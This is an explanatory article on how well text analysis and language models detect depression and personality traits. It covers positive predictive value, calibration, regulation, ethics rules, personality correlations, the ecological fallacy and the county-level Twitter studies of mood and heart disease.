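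If a tool reports a probability, developers should check that it is calibrated. Among people given a risk of 30 percent, for example, about 30 in 100 should have the condition. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the tool ranks people, and halving everyone's risk leaves the ranking unchanged. A model calibrated in a hospital where half the patients are depressed will probably overstate the risk for office workers. Only one of the ten studies in Arias de la Torre and colleagues' review included a calibration curve.

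Developers also need to report accuracy for each group of people who will use the tool. Only one of the ten studies gave separate results for men and women, and the two sets of results were almost identical. But Rai and colleagues found that familiar markers of depression did not work for Black Americans, a failure that an overall average could conceal.

### How many of the flagged people are ill?

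A person who receives a flag will want to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the group:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

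The fraction is the share of the whole group that the tool flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags, correctly or not.

Suppose a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70 screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. It flags 70 of the 100, but also 270 of the 900 who are not depressed, so only 21 percent of the 340 people flagged are depressed. If only 20 of the 1,000 were depressed, that share would fall to about 5 percent.

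| Base rate | Ill and flagged | Well but flagged | Ill but missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 270 | 30 | 21% |
| 2% | 14 | 294 | 6 | under 5% |

Published models show the same effect. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists the accuracy of 15 models. One, from a 2018 study by Ricard and colleagues, had a sensitivity of 57 percent and a specificity of 77 percent among 749 people, 9 percent of whom were depressed according to a questionnaire. Those figures imply a PPV of about 20 percent.

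A high PPV can also mislead a buyer. A 2024 model by Jihoon and colleagues had a sensitivity of 96 percent but a specificity of only 25 percent, so it flagged three-quarters of the people who were not depressed. Its PPV was still about 82 percent, because 78 percent of participants were depressed. In a group where 10 percent were depressed, the PPV would fall to about 12 percent.

A false flag can cause worry, an unnecessary appointment or treatment for an illness the person does not have. Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, name stigma and loss of privacy as reasons for caution, and a flag can lead to either, whether or not it is correct. A missed case can delay treatment, especially if the person or a doctor takes the lack of a flag as reassurance. In the 10 percent example, 30 of the 660 people without a flag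 are depressed.

The right cut-off for flagging someone depends on what happens after the flag. A false flag does little harm if the person is privately offered a questionnaire, but much more if an employer sees it. For suicide alerts, false alarms and missed cases can both do serious harm.

### Is the tool better than asking?

The PHQ-9 takes a few minutes and costs nothing, so a text model needs some advantage over it. In the 2001 study that established the questionnaire in primary care, the sensitivity and specificity of a score of 10 or more for major depression were both 88 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent, the PPV would be 45 percent, more than twice that of the example above.

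Arias de la Torre and colleagues concluded that language models perform about as well as such questionnaires, but noted that all ten studies had relied at least partly on questionnaires or rating scales with standard cut-offs to decide who was depressed. Such a test counts every disagreement with the questionnaire as the model's mistake, so it cannot show that the model is as good as the questionnaire at finding depression. A fair comparison would give the same people the questionnaire, the text analysis and a clinical interview, and use the interview to judge the other two.

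A text model might still be useful where asking is difficult, for example to notice a change between appointments in a patient who has agreed to it. Its developers would then have to show that acting on the result helps. The most direct way is a randomised trial in which clinicians see the tool's results for half the patients and provide usual care to the rest, and researchers compare the two groups' symptoms some months later. An accurate tool could fail such a trial if most of the people it found were already in treatment, or if no therapist was available to see the others.

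### Have newer studies improved?

Clinical validation is still uncommon, although researchers now discuss these problems more openly and some have adopted better labels. In *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues (2023) found that only 16 of 119 datasets contained ground truth about users' mental health. Zhang and colleagues looked for studies of depression that used a clinical diagnosis or a PHQ-9 score as the label. They read 451 papers and rejected 253 because of their labels. After they excluded others for reasons such as using only public datasets, 11 remained. The two reviews used different criteria, so their figures do not form a trend.

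The 15 models in those 11 studies did fairly well, with a pooled correlation of 0.605 with the labels, but Zhang and colleagues estimated that a future study's result could fall anywhere from 0.14 to 0.85. Models trained on clinicians' diagnoses had a higher correlation (0.69) than those trained on questionnaires (0.50). The type of text, rather than better labels, may explain the difference. All seven questionnaire-based models analysed written text, while seven of the eight diagnosis-based models analysed transcribed speech, much of it from clinical interviews, where patients tend to talk about their symptoms.

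Clinicians have helped label several newer datasets. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist marked individual sentences in Reddit posts for the nine symptoms of depression. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) describes 1,017 posts that mental health professionals labelled in a similar way. Expert labelling improves on keyword searches and could help a model find relevant passages. But the labels describe posts rather than patients, and the second paper lists clinical validation of screening tools as future work.

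Other projects have mainly added more data. For *MindSET*, Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) collected over 13 million Reddit posts and, lacking clinical ground truth, treated users' statements about their own diagnoses as "gold labels". Their search method identifies such statements with a reported accuracy of 96.4 percent, but that figure does not measure how many of the writers had the condition. Models trained on the new data beat earlier results by up to 18 points on F1, but this does not establish clinical validity, since Ernala and colleagues' first model also looked excellent on its own data.

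Datasets from outside social media also vary in quality. Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 of them in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, with labels that ranged from diagnostic interviews to keyword searches. Most of the papers did not explain why they used a particular labelling method. Clinical data remain scarce because patients must consent, ethics boards must approve the work and the records are hard to share safely. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) lists limited clinical validation among the field's enduring problems.

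### Medical devices and "wellness" products

The law requires some developers to provide clinical evidence, depending largely on what they claim their software is for. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also does not apply its device requirements to low-risk products whose makers claim only general wellness benefits, such as help managing stress.

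The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly covers software that the manufacturer intends for diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease, but not software for lifestyle and wellbeing. Software that informs diagnostic decisions usually needs assessment by an independent body before it can be sold.

Two companies could therefore sell the same model under different rules. If one advertises that its app "detects early signs of depression", the app is probably a medical device. If the other promises to help users "understand their mood", it can probably sell its app as a wellness product without showing regulators any clinical evidence. A user who sees "low mood: 82%" every morning might draw the same conclusion from either app. A disclaimer in the small print is not enough to exempt an app, because regulators also consider advertising and other evidence of what the maker intends.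 A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside these rules because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis, even if some users ask it for one.

Medical-device status does not guarantee that a tool helps patients. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and makers can do this without a trial of whether patients do better.

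### Ethical rules for judging people at a distance

Rocca and colleagues' ELLIPS is a set of questions for researchers who use language models to infer psychiatric conditions. It draws on seven principles: autonomy, beneficence, justice, responsible scientific inference, credit allocation, transparency and social responsibility. Here, credit allocation means making proper use of existing knowledge, including what psychiatrists know about diagnosis. The questions cover a project from choosing what to predict, through data, model design and testing, to sharing the model and using it in a clinic.

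Many of the questions concern decisions that developers make before they have results. Would a system that predicts this trait support a clinician's judgement or replace it? Did the people whose writing trains the model agree to this use? When will its predictions be unreliable, and how will clinicians and patients find out?

Rocca and colleagues apply the ELLIPS toolkit to autism. Most autism studies compare autistic people with people who have no developmental condition, but clinicians more often have to decide between autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), social anxiety and combinations of them. The toolkit therefore steers developers towards measuring specific traits, such as anxiety or difficulty in focusing attention, which could help with that decision. Rocca and colleagues also warn that someone could use a model that predicts autism to screen job applicants. However,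 ELLIPS has no pass mark and nobody enforces it, so a developer can answer every question and still release a poor tool.

Psychiatrists have an older rule about judging people they have not met. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. More than a thousand replied that he was not, and Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater Rule, which forbids psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorisation to speak.

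The rule binds only the association's members, not software companies or managers with chatbots, but the reasons for it also apply to software that diagnoses people from their messages. The software has not examined the writer, and the writer may not have agreed to any assessment. Critics of the rule argue that a long public record can reveal more than a short interview, and that psychiatrists sometimes assess people from records alone, for instance in court cases about someone who has died. But in those cases the psychiatrist can usually consult medical files and people who knew the person, and has to defend the opinion in court.

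### Does it help to call it screening?

Developers can answer much of this criticism by saying that their tool only screens people and leaves diagnosis to clinicians. Medicine accepts screening tests with many false alarms. Most women recalled after a routine mammogram do not have cancer, and further tests identify those who do. A PPV of 21 percent could be acceptable if a follow-up assessment likewise identified the true cases.

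Suppose the 340 people flagged by the text model in the earlier example all take a second test, the PHQ-9, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 88 percent. If the two tests make their errors independently, about 62 depressed people and 32 others will test positive both times, and the PPV will rise to 66 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because a person without depression who writes gloomily may also answer a questionnaire gloomily.

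But giving the PHQ-9 to all 1,000 people from the start would find 88 of the 100 depressed people instead of 62, though it would also produce 108 false positives instead of 32. Using the text model first saves 660 people a few minutes each but misses 26 more depressed people. That is a poor trade wherever everyone could answer the questionnaire, such as in a doctor's waiting room. It makes more sense where offering the questionnaire to everyone is impractical.

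The defence also depends on a second stage taking place. If an app tells users they show signs of depression and offers nothing more, or if a manager sees the flag before any clinician does, the flag has much the same effect as a diagnosis.

Experts disagree about whether screening everyone for depression helps, even with a good questionnaire. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it for adults, but the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommended against routine screening in 2013 because it found no good evidence that screening improved patients' health.

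## How well does writing predict personality?

Everyday writing contains only weak evidence of personality. Language models' estimates from social media posts usually have a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 with people's questionnaire scores. The correlation can exceed 0.4 when people answer questions that bring out their traits, but even then the estimate for any one person can be far off.

### How psychologists measure a trait

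Psychologists usually measure the Big Five with a questionnaire. One free questionnaire, the IPIP-50, has ten statements for each trait, and people rate how accurately each one describes them. For conscientiousness, the statements include "I am always prepared" and, scored in reverse, "I leave my belongings around". Reversed statements stop people from getting a high score just by agreeing with everything. A person's total means little by itself, so psychologists compare it with other people's totals.

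Traits last, by definition, so a good questionnaire should give similar results when people retake it a few weeks later. For full-length Big Five questionnaires, the two sets of scores typically correlate at about 0.8. Ratings from informants, such as a partner or close friend, usually correlate with self-ratings at about 0.4 to 0.6. The ratings can differ because a friend may never see how someone behaves at work, and people may describe themselves too kindly.

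Depression researchers can check a model against a clinical interview, but personality has no equivalent. Most studies therefore compare text with the writer's own answers to a questionnaire, which is cheap and draws on years of self-observation. Questionnaire scores also predict, to some extent, how people fare in relationships and at work. But *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of validation "inherently circular", because nobody can observe a person's true personality directly.

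### Word counts and the Big Five

*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) was the first meta-analysis of LIWC and the Big Five. It covered 52 of LIWC's word categories and 31 samples, with 85,724 people in total. Even the categories most closely related to each trait had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.14 with people's own questionnaire scores. Together, the 52 categories explained an average of 5.1 percent of the variation in a trait, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23. The relations were mostly stronger in longer texts.

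The same categories explained 38.5 percent of the variation when observers, rather than the writers themselves, rated the traits. Koutsoumpis and colleagues treat the observer results as showing which cues people use to form an impression of someone. The same string of complaints can influence both an observer's rating and a program's, so, as with emotion labels, their agreement shows how a text comes across more than what its writer is like. Only 20 of the 260 possible pairings of a trait with a word category showed a relation with both self-ratings and observer ratings, and these are the "kernel of truth" in the paper's title.

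### Language models and Facebook posts

Researchers estimate personality with a language model by giving it some text, a description of each trait and a rating scale. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (2025), for example, instructs GPT-4o to consider order, self-discipline and deliberation when it rates conscientiousness from 1 to 5.

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's personality traits from their Facebook status updates. The estimates correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33. They were about as accurate as those of earlier programs trained specifically for the task. On several traits, the estimates were more accurate for women and for younger people.

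Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on posts that 1,214 Italian Facebook users had written in the two years before completing a questionnaire. They asked each model for every rating ten times and averaged the results. Even then, the correlations ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness, no better than Peters and Matz had found. Three-quarters of the users were women and nearly three-quarters were aged 18 to 25. If those groups are easier to assess, the models might do worse with adults in general.

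The questionnaire was part of the problem, because it had only two questions per trait. For openness, the internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to the two questions agree, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Random error in a questionnaire lowers the correlation that even an excellent model could achieve. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which would raise the figure for openness from 0.31 to 0.31/√0.42, or about 0.48. This is probably too high, because short questionnaires deliberately ask about different sides of a trait, so answers to two good questions may differ for reasons other than random error.

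### Why it helps to ask the right questions

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three language models on interviews with American adults in studies of how people cope with events such as illness or stress at work. The interviews covered recent emotional and social experiences, and participants completed a ten-question personality questionnaire in the same session. On most traits, the models did worse than those in the Facebook studies.

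Matšenas and colleagues instead wrote 20 questions to elicit the Big Five traits, four for each trait. One for conscientiousness was "What's one important thing you had to get done this week?" Gemini 2.5 Flash asked each question in a separate chat and followed up on the answers. Participants could send up to ten messages per chat. A second model then scored all 20 transcripts together, and the researchers compared its scores with participants' IPIP-50 scores.

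| Trait | Facebook posts (1,214 people) | Interviews about recent experiences (518 people), best of three models | Chats about traits (33 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.15 or less | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.15 or less | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.15 or less | 0.38 |
| Neuroticism | 0.18 | 0.15 or less | 0.44 |

The chat results are very uncertain because they come from only 33 people. The correlation for conscientiousness was 0.42, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The studies also used different models and questionnaires, so the type of text may not explain the whole difference.

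A larger experiment avoids some of these problems. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Peters and colleagues in which 600 Americans talked to GPT-4 and completed a 60-question personality questionnaire. In the conversations, GPT-4 either tried to assess the person's personality, tried to get to know them, or acted as a neutral assistant. The correlation between GPT-4's personality estimates and the questionnaire scores averaged about 0.44 when GPT-4 was trying to assess personality, and was lowest when it acted as an assistant.

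Direct questions make everyone provide evidence about the same traits, and follow-up questions can clear up a vague answer. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet may reveal nothing about how sociable they are. Social media users choose what to reveal, and two people who post only about football may be impossible to tell apart on conscientiousness. Zhu's interviews had a different weakness, because most people sound worried when they describe a serious illness, even if they rarely worry about anything else.

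Some of the advantage of asking is less impressive than it looks because, as in the mirror evaluations of depression, the questions can resemble those on the questionnaire. One of Matšenas's chat questions was whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. This is close to a questionnaire item on extraversion, so the two scores should agree.

Personality may be harder to predict when the writing task does not ask about the traits. In a study by Derner and colleagues, 155 Czech participants each wrote four letters of about 200 words, including a cover letter and an apology. GPT-4 rated the writers as low, medium or high on each trait, but less accurately than their partners and two outside raters did. It often chose "high" and rarely chose "low", which would make it poor at identifying people who are low on a trait.

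Very short texts are especially weak evidence. When Zhu and colleagues gave a fourth model, GPT-4o Mini, only about 75 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With about 750 words, the correlations for agreeableness and conscientiousness rose to 0.22 and 0.21, and using the full interview did not raise them further. In WashU's *What do our words say about our minds?*, the psychologist Joshua Oltmanns says it is an open question how many words are needed for real insight into a person. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies. Current models may infer more from the same text, but the information in that text still limits what they can infer.

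### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Language models often give nearly the same personality scores when someone submits the same text again. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o Mini three times on each interview, and agreement between the runs ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness, where 1 is perfect agreement. This consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a model can make the same error every time.

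Scores change much more when the text changes. Marengo and colleagues compared the models' estimates from one year of a person's posts with those from the next. Even when they averaged the two models' estimates, the correlations were only 0.44 for conscientiousness and 0.60 for openness. People's personalities rarely change that much in a year, so much of the difference probably came from what they happened to post. In the second year, people posted only 35 times on average.

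Agreement between two models is also poor evidence that either is right. Ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini matched each other far more closely than they matched users' questionnaire scores. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.83 between the models but only 0.27 with the questionnaire. The models probably relied on the same cues and made many of the same mistakes. If a manager gets similar profiles from two products, the second is therefore not independent confirmation of the first.

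In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) had ChatGPT 4 give a confidence score from 0 to 1 with each personality estimate, but these scores were a poor guide to the estimates' accuracy.

People also cannot reliably confirm a profile by recognising themselves in it. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality description, telling each that it was based on their own test. They rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Matšenas's participants rated the accuracy of both their chat and questionnaire results at about 4 out of 5.

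### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

Suppose a model estimates how conscientious two randomly chosen people are. How often will the person with the higher estimate also have the higher questionnaire score? If the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning roughly that both are bell-shaped and have a straight-line relation with even scatter, the chance is:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

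The arcsine is in radians. When r is 0.3, the arcsine is about 0.305, so P is 0.5 + 0.097, or about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The formula comes from geometry. The differences between the two people on the two measures also have a correlation of r, and can be drawn as two axes at an angle whose cosine is r. The probability that the measures rank the pair in opposite orders is that angle divided by 180 degrees. For an r of 0.3, the angle is about 72.5 degrees, so this happens about 40 percent of the time. The same calculation gives the chance that a model places someone in the correct half of the population, above or below average.

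A correlation also determines how much a score reduces the error in a guess about one person. Without any information about a person, the best guess is the average. A score that correlates with the trait at r reduces the typical error to √(1 − r²) times the error of guessing the average. When r is 0.3, this is 0.954, so the error shrinks by only about 5 percent.

| Correlation (r) | Where it occurs | Pairs in the right order | Reduction in error |
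|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Word counts | 57% | 3% |
| 0.30 | Language models and Facebook posts | 60% | 5% |
| 0.44 | GPT-4 chats that assess personality | 65% | 10% |
| 0.80 | A questionnaire repeated weeks later | 80% | 40% |

Suppose a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with questionnaire scores puts someone at the 90th percentile for conscientiousness. The best estimate of that person's questionnaire score is only about the 65th percentile, and 95 percent of such people would score between about the 7th and 99th percentiles. About one in three would score below average, which a manager who read "highly conscientious" on a dashboard would have no reason to expect.

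### What text might add to a questionnaire

Text measures spare participants another survey. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes PsyProxy, a tool that measures concepts such as trust, loneliness and burnout in existing text. Donald Edmondson, a behavioural medicine researcher who works with one of the scientists behind it, argues that people's own words often contain information that researchers "would never have thought to ask about directly".

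Text may also reveal things that people cannot report accurately. Psychologists who study implicit motives, such as a need for achievement or power, ask people to write stories about pictures, and trained coders score the stories. What people say they want often differs from the motives in their stories, so a low correlation between story scores and a questionnaire is not necessarily a fault. *Motivational Computing* (Ring, 2026) describes over a decade of work with psychologists to automate this scoring, including a recent paper that validates a new model. The software has a narrower task than a product that infers character from emails, because it copies an established scoring method and applies it to stories written for that purpose.

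A weak match with a questionnaire does not show whether a text measure is useful, because the mismatch could come from random error or from something the questionnaire misses. Developers who think their tool captures more than self-report does could test whether its scores predict informants' ratings or later behaviour better than a questionnaire alone.

### A claim of 90 percent accuracy

On 12 November 2026, the New York company millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026), the company says the model assesses 50 traits, in areas such as motivation, decision-making and responses to stress, with 90 percent predictive accuracy. It also says it checked the results against established psychological assessments and participants' later behaviour. The research behind the model involved more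 than 7,000 participants, and psychologists annotated over 35 million words.

Neither that article nor an earlier press release by Waxell and millionways (2026) explains what counts as an accurate prediction. The press release lists outputs such as "trust formation" and "motive alignment" but gives no accuracy figure. MoveTheNeedle.news also found that the company's research page says the model does not infer intent, while the launch announcement says it predicts intent.

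The meaning of 90 percent depends heavily on how the company calculated it. If it means that the model puts 90 percent of people in the correct half of the population on a trait, its predictions would have to correlate with people's measured scores at about 0.95. That is higher than most questionnaires achieve when the same people take them twice.

Other scoring methods make 90 percent accuracy easy to reach. In Zhu and colleagues' interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini's openness ratings were within one step of the participant's own score 90 percent of the time. But only 42 percent matched exactly, and for every trait, agreement was barely better than chance. An uneven split between categories can also inflate accuracy. In one collection of Reddit posts that Di Cursi and colleagues used, only 18 percent of the texts came from people classed as conscientious, so a program that labeled every text "not conscientious"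 would be right 82 percent of the time.

Even if the model were right 90 percent of the time on every trait, a profile of 50 traits would contain five errors on average, and the reader would not know which traits were wrong.

To make the figure meaningful, millionways would need to say which traits and behaviours it covers, what kind of text and how much of it the model analysed, and how well a simple guess would have done. It would also need to report results for each trait and for different groups of people, using only people who had not contributed to the training data. MoveTheNeedle.news adds that, for a claim about behaviour, the company should define in advance what it is predicting. To test a claim that someone handles conflict well at work, researchers would have to wait until that person faced a real disagreement and then record what happened.

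## Why can a group average be sound when a verdict on one person is not?

A text score that is nearly useless for one person can still give a dependable average for thousands of people, because random errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. This works only if the errors are random. Even then, the average may be a poor guide to any one member of the group.

### How averaging reveals a small difference

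Suppose researchers use residents' posts to compare the mood of two towns. They scale both true mood and the text scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 1. The scores correlate with true mood at 0.3, about the figure for personality estimates from Facebook posts. Average mood is slightly lower in one town than in the other, by 0.2 SD.

When two measures are standardised, their correlation is also the slope of the line that predicts one from the other. With a correlation of 0.3, people whose mood is 1 SD higher score 0.3 SD higher on average. The towns' average moods differ by 0.2 SD, so we expect their average scores to differ by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 SD.

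Researchers can detect this gap if it is large compared with its standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the measured gap. For two groups of n people each, the standard error is √(1/n + 1/n). With 5,000 people in each town, it is √(2/5,000), or 0.02. The gap is three times the standard error, so chance alone would produce one that big only about 3 times in 1,000.

| People in each town | Standard error | Gap of 0.06 divided by standard error |
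|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 6.0 |

The larger sample does not make the individual scores more accurate. If the researchers picked one person at random from each town, the one from the happier town would have the higher score only about 52 percent of the time. Even a perfect measure of mood would raise this only to 56 percent, because the range of moods in the two towns is almost the same.

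For two teams of ten (the first row of the table), the gap between average scores would have to be about 0.9 to exceed twice its standard error, which implies a true difference in mood of about 3 SD. Real teams rarely differ that much, so a workplace dashboard that ranks them by average score would mostly reflect chance.

### Errors that do not cancel out

The calculation assumes that scores relate to mood in the same way in both towns. Medical Xpress (2015) quoted the computer scientist H. Andrew Schwartz as saying that differences between places would still be visible if everyone were slightly more positive on Twitter than in real life. That is true if people exaggerate equally everywhere. But if residents of the unhappier town exaggerated more, adding 0.06 to their scores, the gap would disappear. If residents of the happier town did so instead, the gap would double to 0.12. Collecting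 more posts would not correct either error. With five million people in each town, the standard error would be below 0.001, which would make researchers very confident in an incorrect estimate of the gap.

The strength of the relation can also differ between groups. The predictions of Rai and colleagues' model correlated with depression scores at 0.39 for White Americans and 0.13 for Black Americans. If mood fell by 0.2 SD in both groups, the average text score would move by about 0.08 SD for White users and less than 0.03 SD for Black users. Black users would appear to be coping better on a chart of the two averages.

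An average also leaves out anyone who does not post, and may include accounts not run by a person. In *Opportunities and challenges of using social media big data*, Tušl, Thelen and colleagues (2022) describe a US study that found 14 percent more expressions of mental health symptoms in tweets from spring 2020 than from spring 2019. They see promise in such tracking during a crisis, but warn about automated accounts, fake accounts and people's tendency to present themselves favourably.

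Changes to a platform can look like changes in mood. In *X-pressing Intimacy*, Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined about 824,000 tweets, posted before and after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, in which people appeared to disclose mental health problems. Words for anxiety and sadness became less common after the purchase. Users may have felt better or become more guarded, or different people may have been posting.

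### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relation between group averages also holds for the individuals in those groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of -0.53. But among individuals, foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

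Tweets can produce the same kind of reversal. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million Gallup survey responses in 1,208 US counties. Counties whose tweets used more of LIWC's positive emotion words had lower average life satisfaction (r = -0.21). Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same survey questions, people who used more positive words reported very slightly higher well-being (r = 0.04). Anyone who applied the county result to individuals would wrongly conclude that people who write cheerfully tend to be unhappy.

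"Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words in the tweets, and they were more common in poorer counties. When Jaidka and colleagues removed them, the correlation between positive words and county happiness changed from -0.13 to 0.13. Conversely, people mention some unpleasant-sounding words, such as "taxes" and "mortgages", more in prosperous places, where residents also tend to be more satisfied with life.

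Researchers can commit the fallacy through their choice of words. In *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, Mayor and Bietti analysed about 30 million tweets grouped by county, but concluded that "ethnic minority individuals" showed higher indicators of depression. County averages alone cannot establish this, because other residents of the same counties may have written the tweets that produced the pattern.

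### Can tweets predict deaths from heart disease?

The best-known regional study is Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues' *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* (2015). The researchers used the locations in people's profiles to link 148 million tweets from 2009 and 2010 to 1,347 US counties. They trained a model to predict each county's death rate from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries. They trained it on nine-tenths of the counties, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every county.

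The predictions correlated with recorded death rates at 0.42. A model using ten standard factors, including income, smoking, diabetes and obesity, reached 0.36. Angry words were more common in counties with more heart disease deaths (r = 0.17), while positive emotion words were less common (r = -0.11).

Twitter users had a median age of about 31, much younger than most people at risk of heart disease. Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledged, "The people tweeting are not the people dying." They suggested that young people's tweets reflect economic and social conditions that also affect their older neighbours. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *A Twitter Eclipse of the Heart*, Eichstaedt, referring to a group of related words, told an audience that "for somebody in this cluster, the risk for heart disease is higher". This may be true of a randomly chosen resident of a county where such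 words are common, but it does not show that the residents who tweet angrily are the ones at risk.

Brown and Coyne (2018), in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, reproduced the heart disease correlations but disputed their interpretation. They repeated the word-count analysis for suicide, which they expected to depend more directly on a community's recent psychological state. In the 741 counties with enough data, the pattern reversed: angry words were associated with fewer suicides (r = -0.17), and tweets about family and friends with more. Brown and Coyne argued that both sets of correlations could be spurious, not that tweets could predict suicide.

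They also found signs that the heart disease result was fragile. After they adjusted for income and education, the correlation between angry words and heart disease deaths was 0.24 in the northern half of the country and -0.02 in the southern half. A few users could dominate a small county's average. One swear word and its variants appeared 9,271 times in tweets from Montgomery County, New York, but only nine times in tweets from Jefferson County, Washington, which has more than half of Montgomery's population. Recorded death rates from this form of heart disease varied almost fourteenfold between counties, compared with about threefold for cancer. Some of that variation may come from how local doctors fill in death certificates.

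Eichstaedt reviewed the critique before publication. In his *Response to Rebuttal Letter*, he objected that Brown and Coyne had not challenged the main result, the model's accuracy on counties outside its training data. Noise in the data should make such predictions worse. He also reported that the suicide correlations mostly disappeared after his team adjusted for altitude and rural population, which earlier research had linked to suicide. A telephone survey measure of poor mental health showed the same pattern with tweets as heart disease did. In PeerJ's *Review History*, a reviewer also judged the evidence for heart disease stronger than the evidence for suicide. Brown and Coyne kept their position, since they had presented the suicide correlations as an example of how easily spurious results arise.

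Eichstaedt's point about testing on new counties is a good answer to the charge that the model had only fitted noise, but it doesn't show what the model learned. Neighbouring counties share vocabulary and perhaps habits of certifying deaths. A random split puts some neighbours in the training data and others in the test data, so the model could have succeeded partly by recognising regions. A correlation of 0.42 explains only about 18 percent of the variation in death rates, and the model's advantage over the ten standard factors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The tweets probably contained information about where heart disease deaths were common, but the study is weak evidence that a community's anger contributes to them.

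### Do regional estimates match surveys?

Surveys provide a more direct test because residents report the feelings that researchers hope to infer. Jaidka and colleagues trained their best models directly on tweets and survey results from other counties. The models' estimates correlated with county survey results at 0.51 to 0.64, whereas none of the methods tested on individual Facebook users reached a correlation of 0.25. Adjusting both samples to match each county's population in age, gender, income and education changed the correlations by less than 0.10.

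However, an index of income and education alone correlated with county life satisfaction at 0.59. When the researchers controlled for income and education, most of the relations between language and well-being weakened considerably. Much of the models' accuracy may therefore come from signs of prosperity. That might be acceptable for a rough map of well-being, but it would be a problem for an official trying to find places that are unhappier than expected for their income.

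*Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) reports weekly estimates of depression and anxiety in US counties, based on about a billion tweets from 2.2 million accounts. For each week in which a user posted at least three times, software calculated depression and anxiety scores from the user's words. The researchers gave more weight to users from under-represented groups, then averaged the scores by county.

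To see how many users an average needed, the researchers split each county's users randomly into two halves and compared the results. On a scale where 1 means identical averages, agreement passed 0.8 with at least 50 users and reached 0.9 with 200. This tests reliability, or consistency, so it cannot detect a bias that both halves share. If everyone in a county joked about being depressed, the two halves would agree even though both averages were wrong.

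Nationally, weekly anxiety scores correlated at 0.67 with worry reported in a Gallup survey, but depression scores correlated at only 0.34 with reported sadness. Mangalik and colleagues also said they could not determine whether people who used depressive language met the criteria for depression.

Daily averages can follow mood too. For *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2022), Pellert, Metzler and colleagues asked users of an Austrian newspaper's website to report their mood each day. The daily averages correlated strongly with the emotional tone of discussions on the site. The survey and the text came from the same community, which avoids some of the problems of comparing Twitter users with a whole county.

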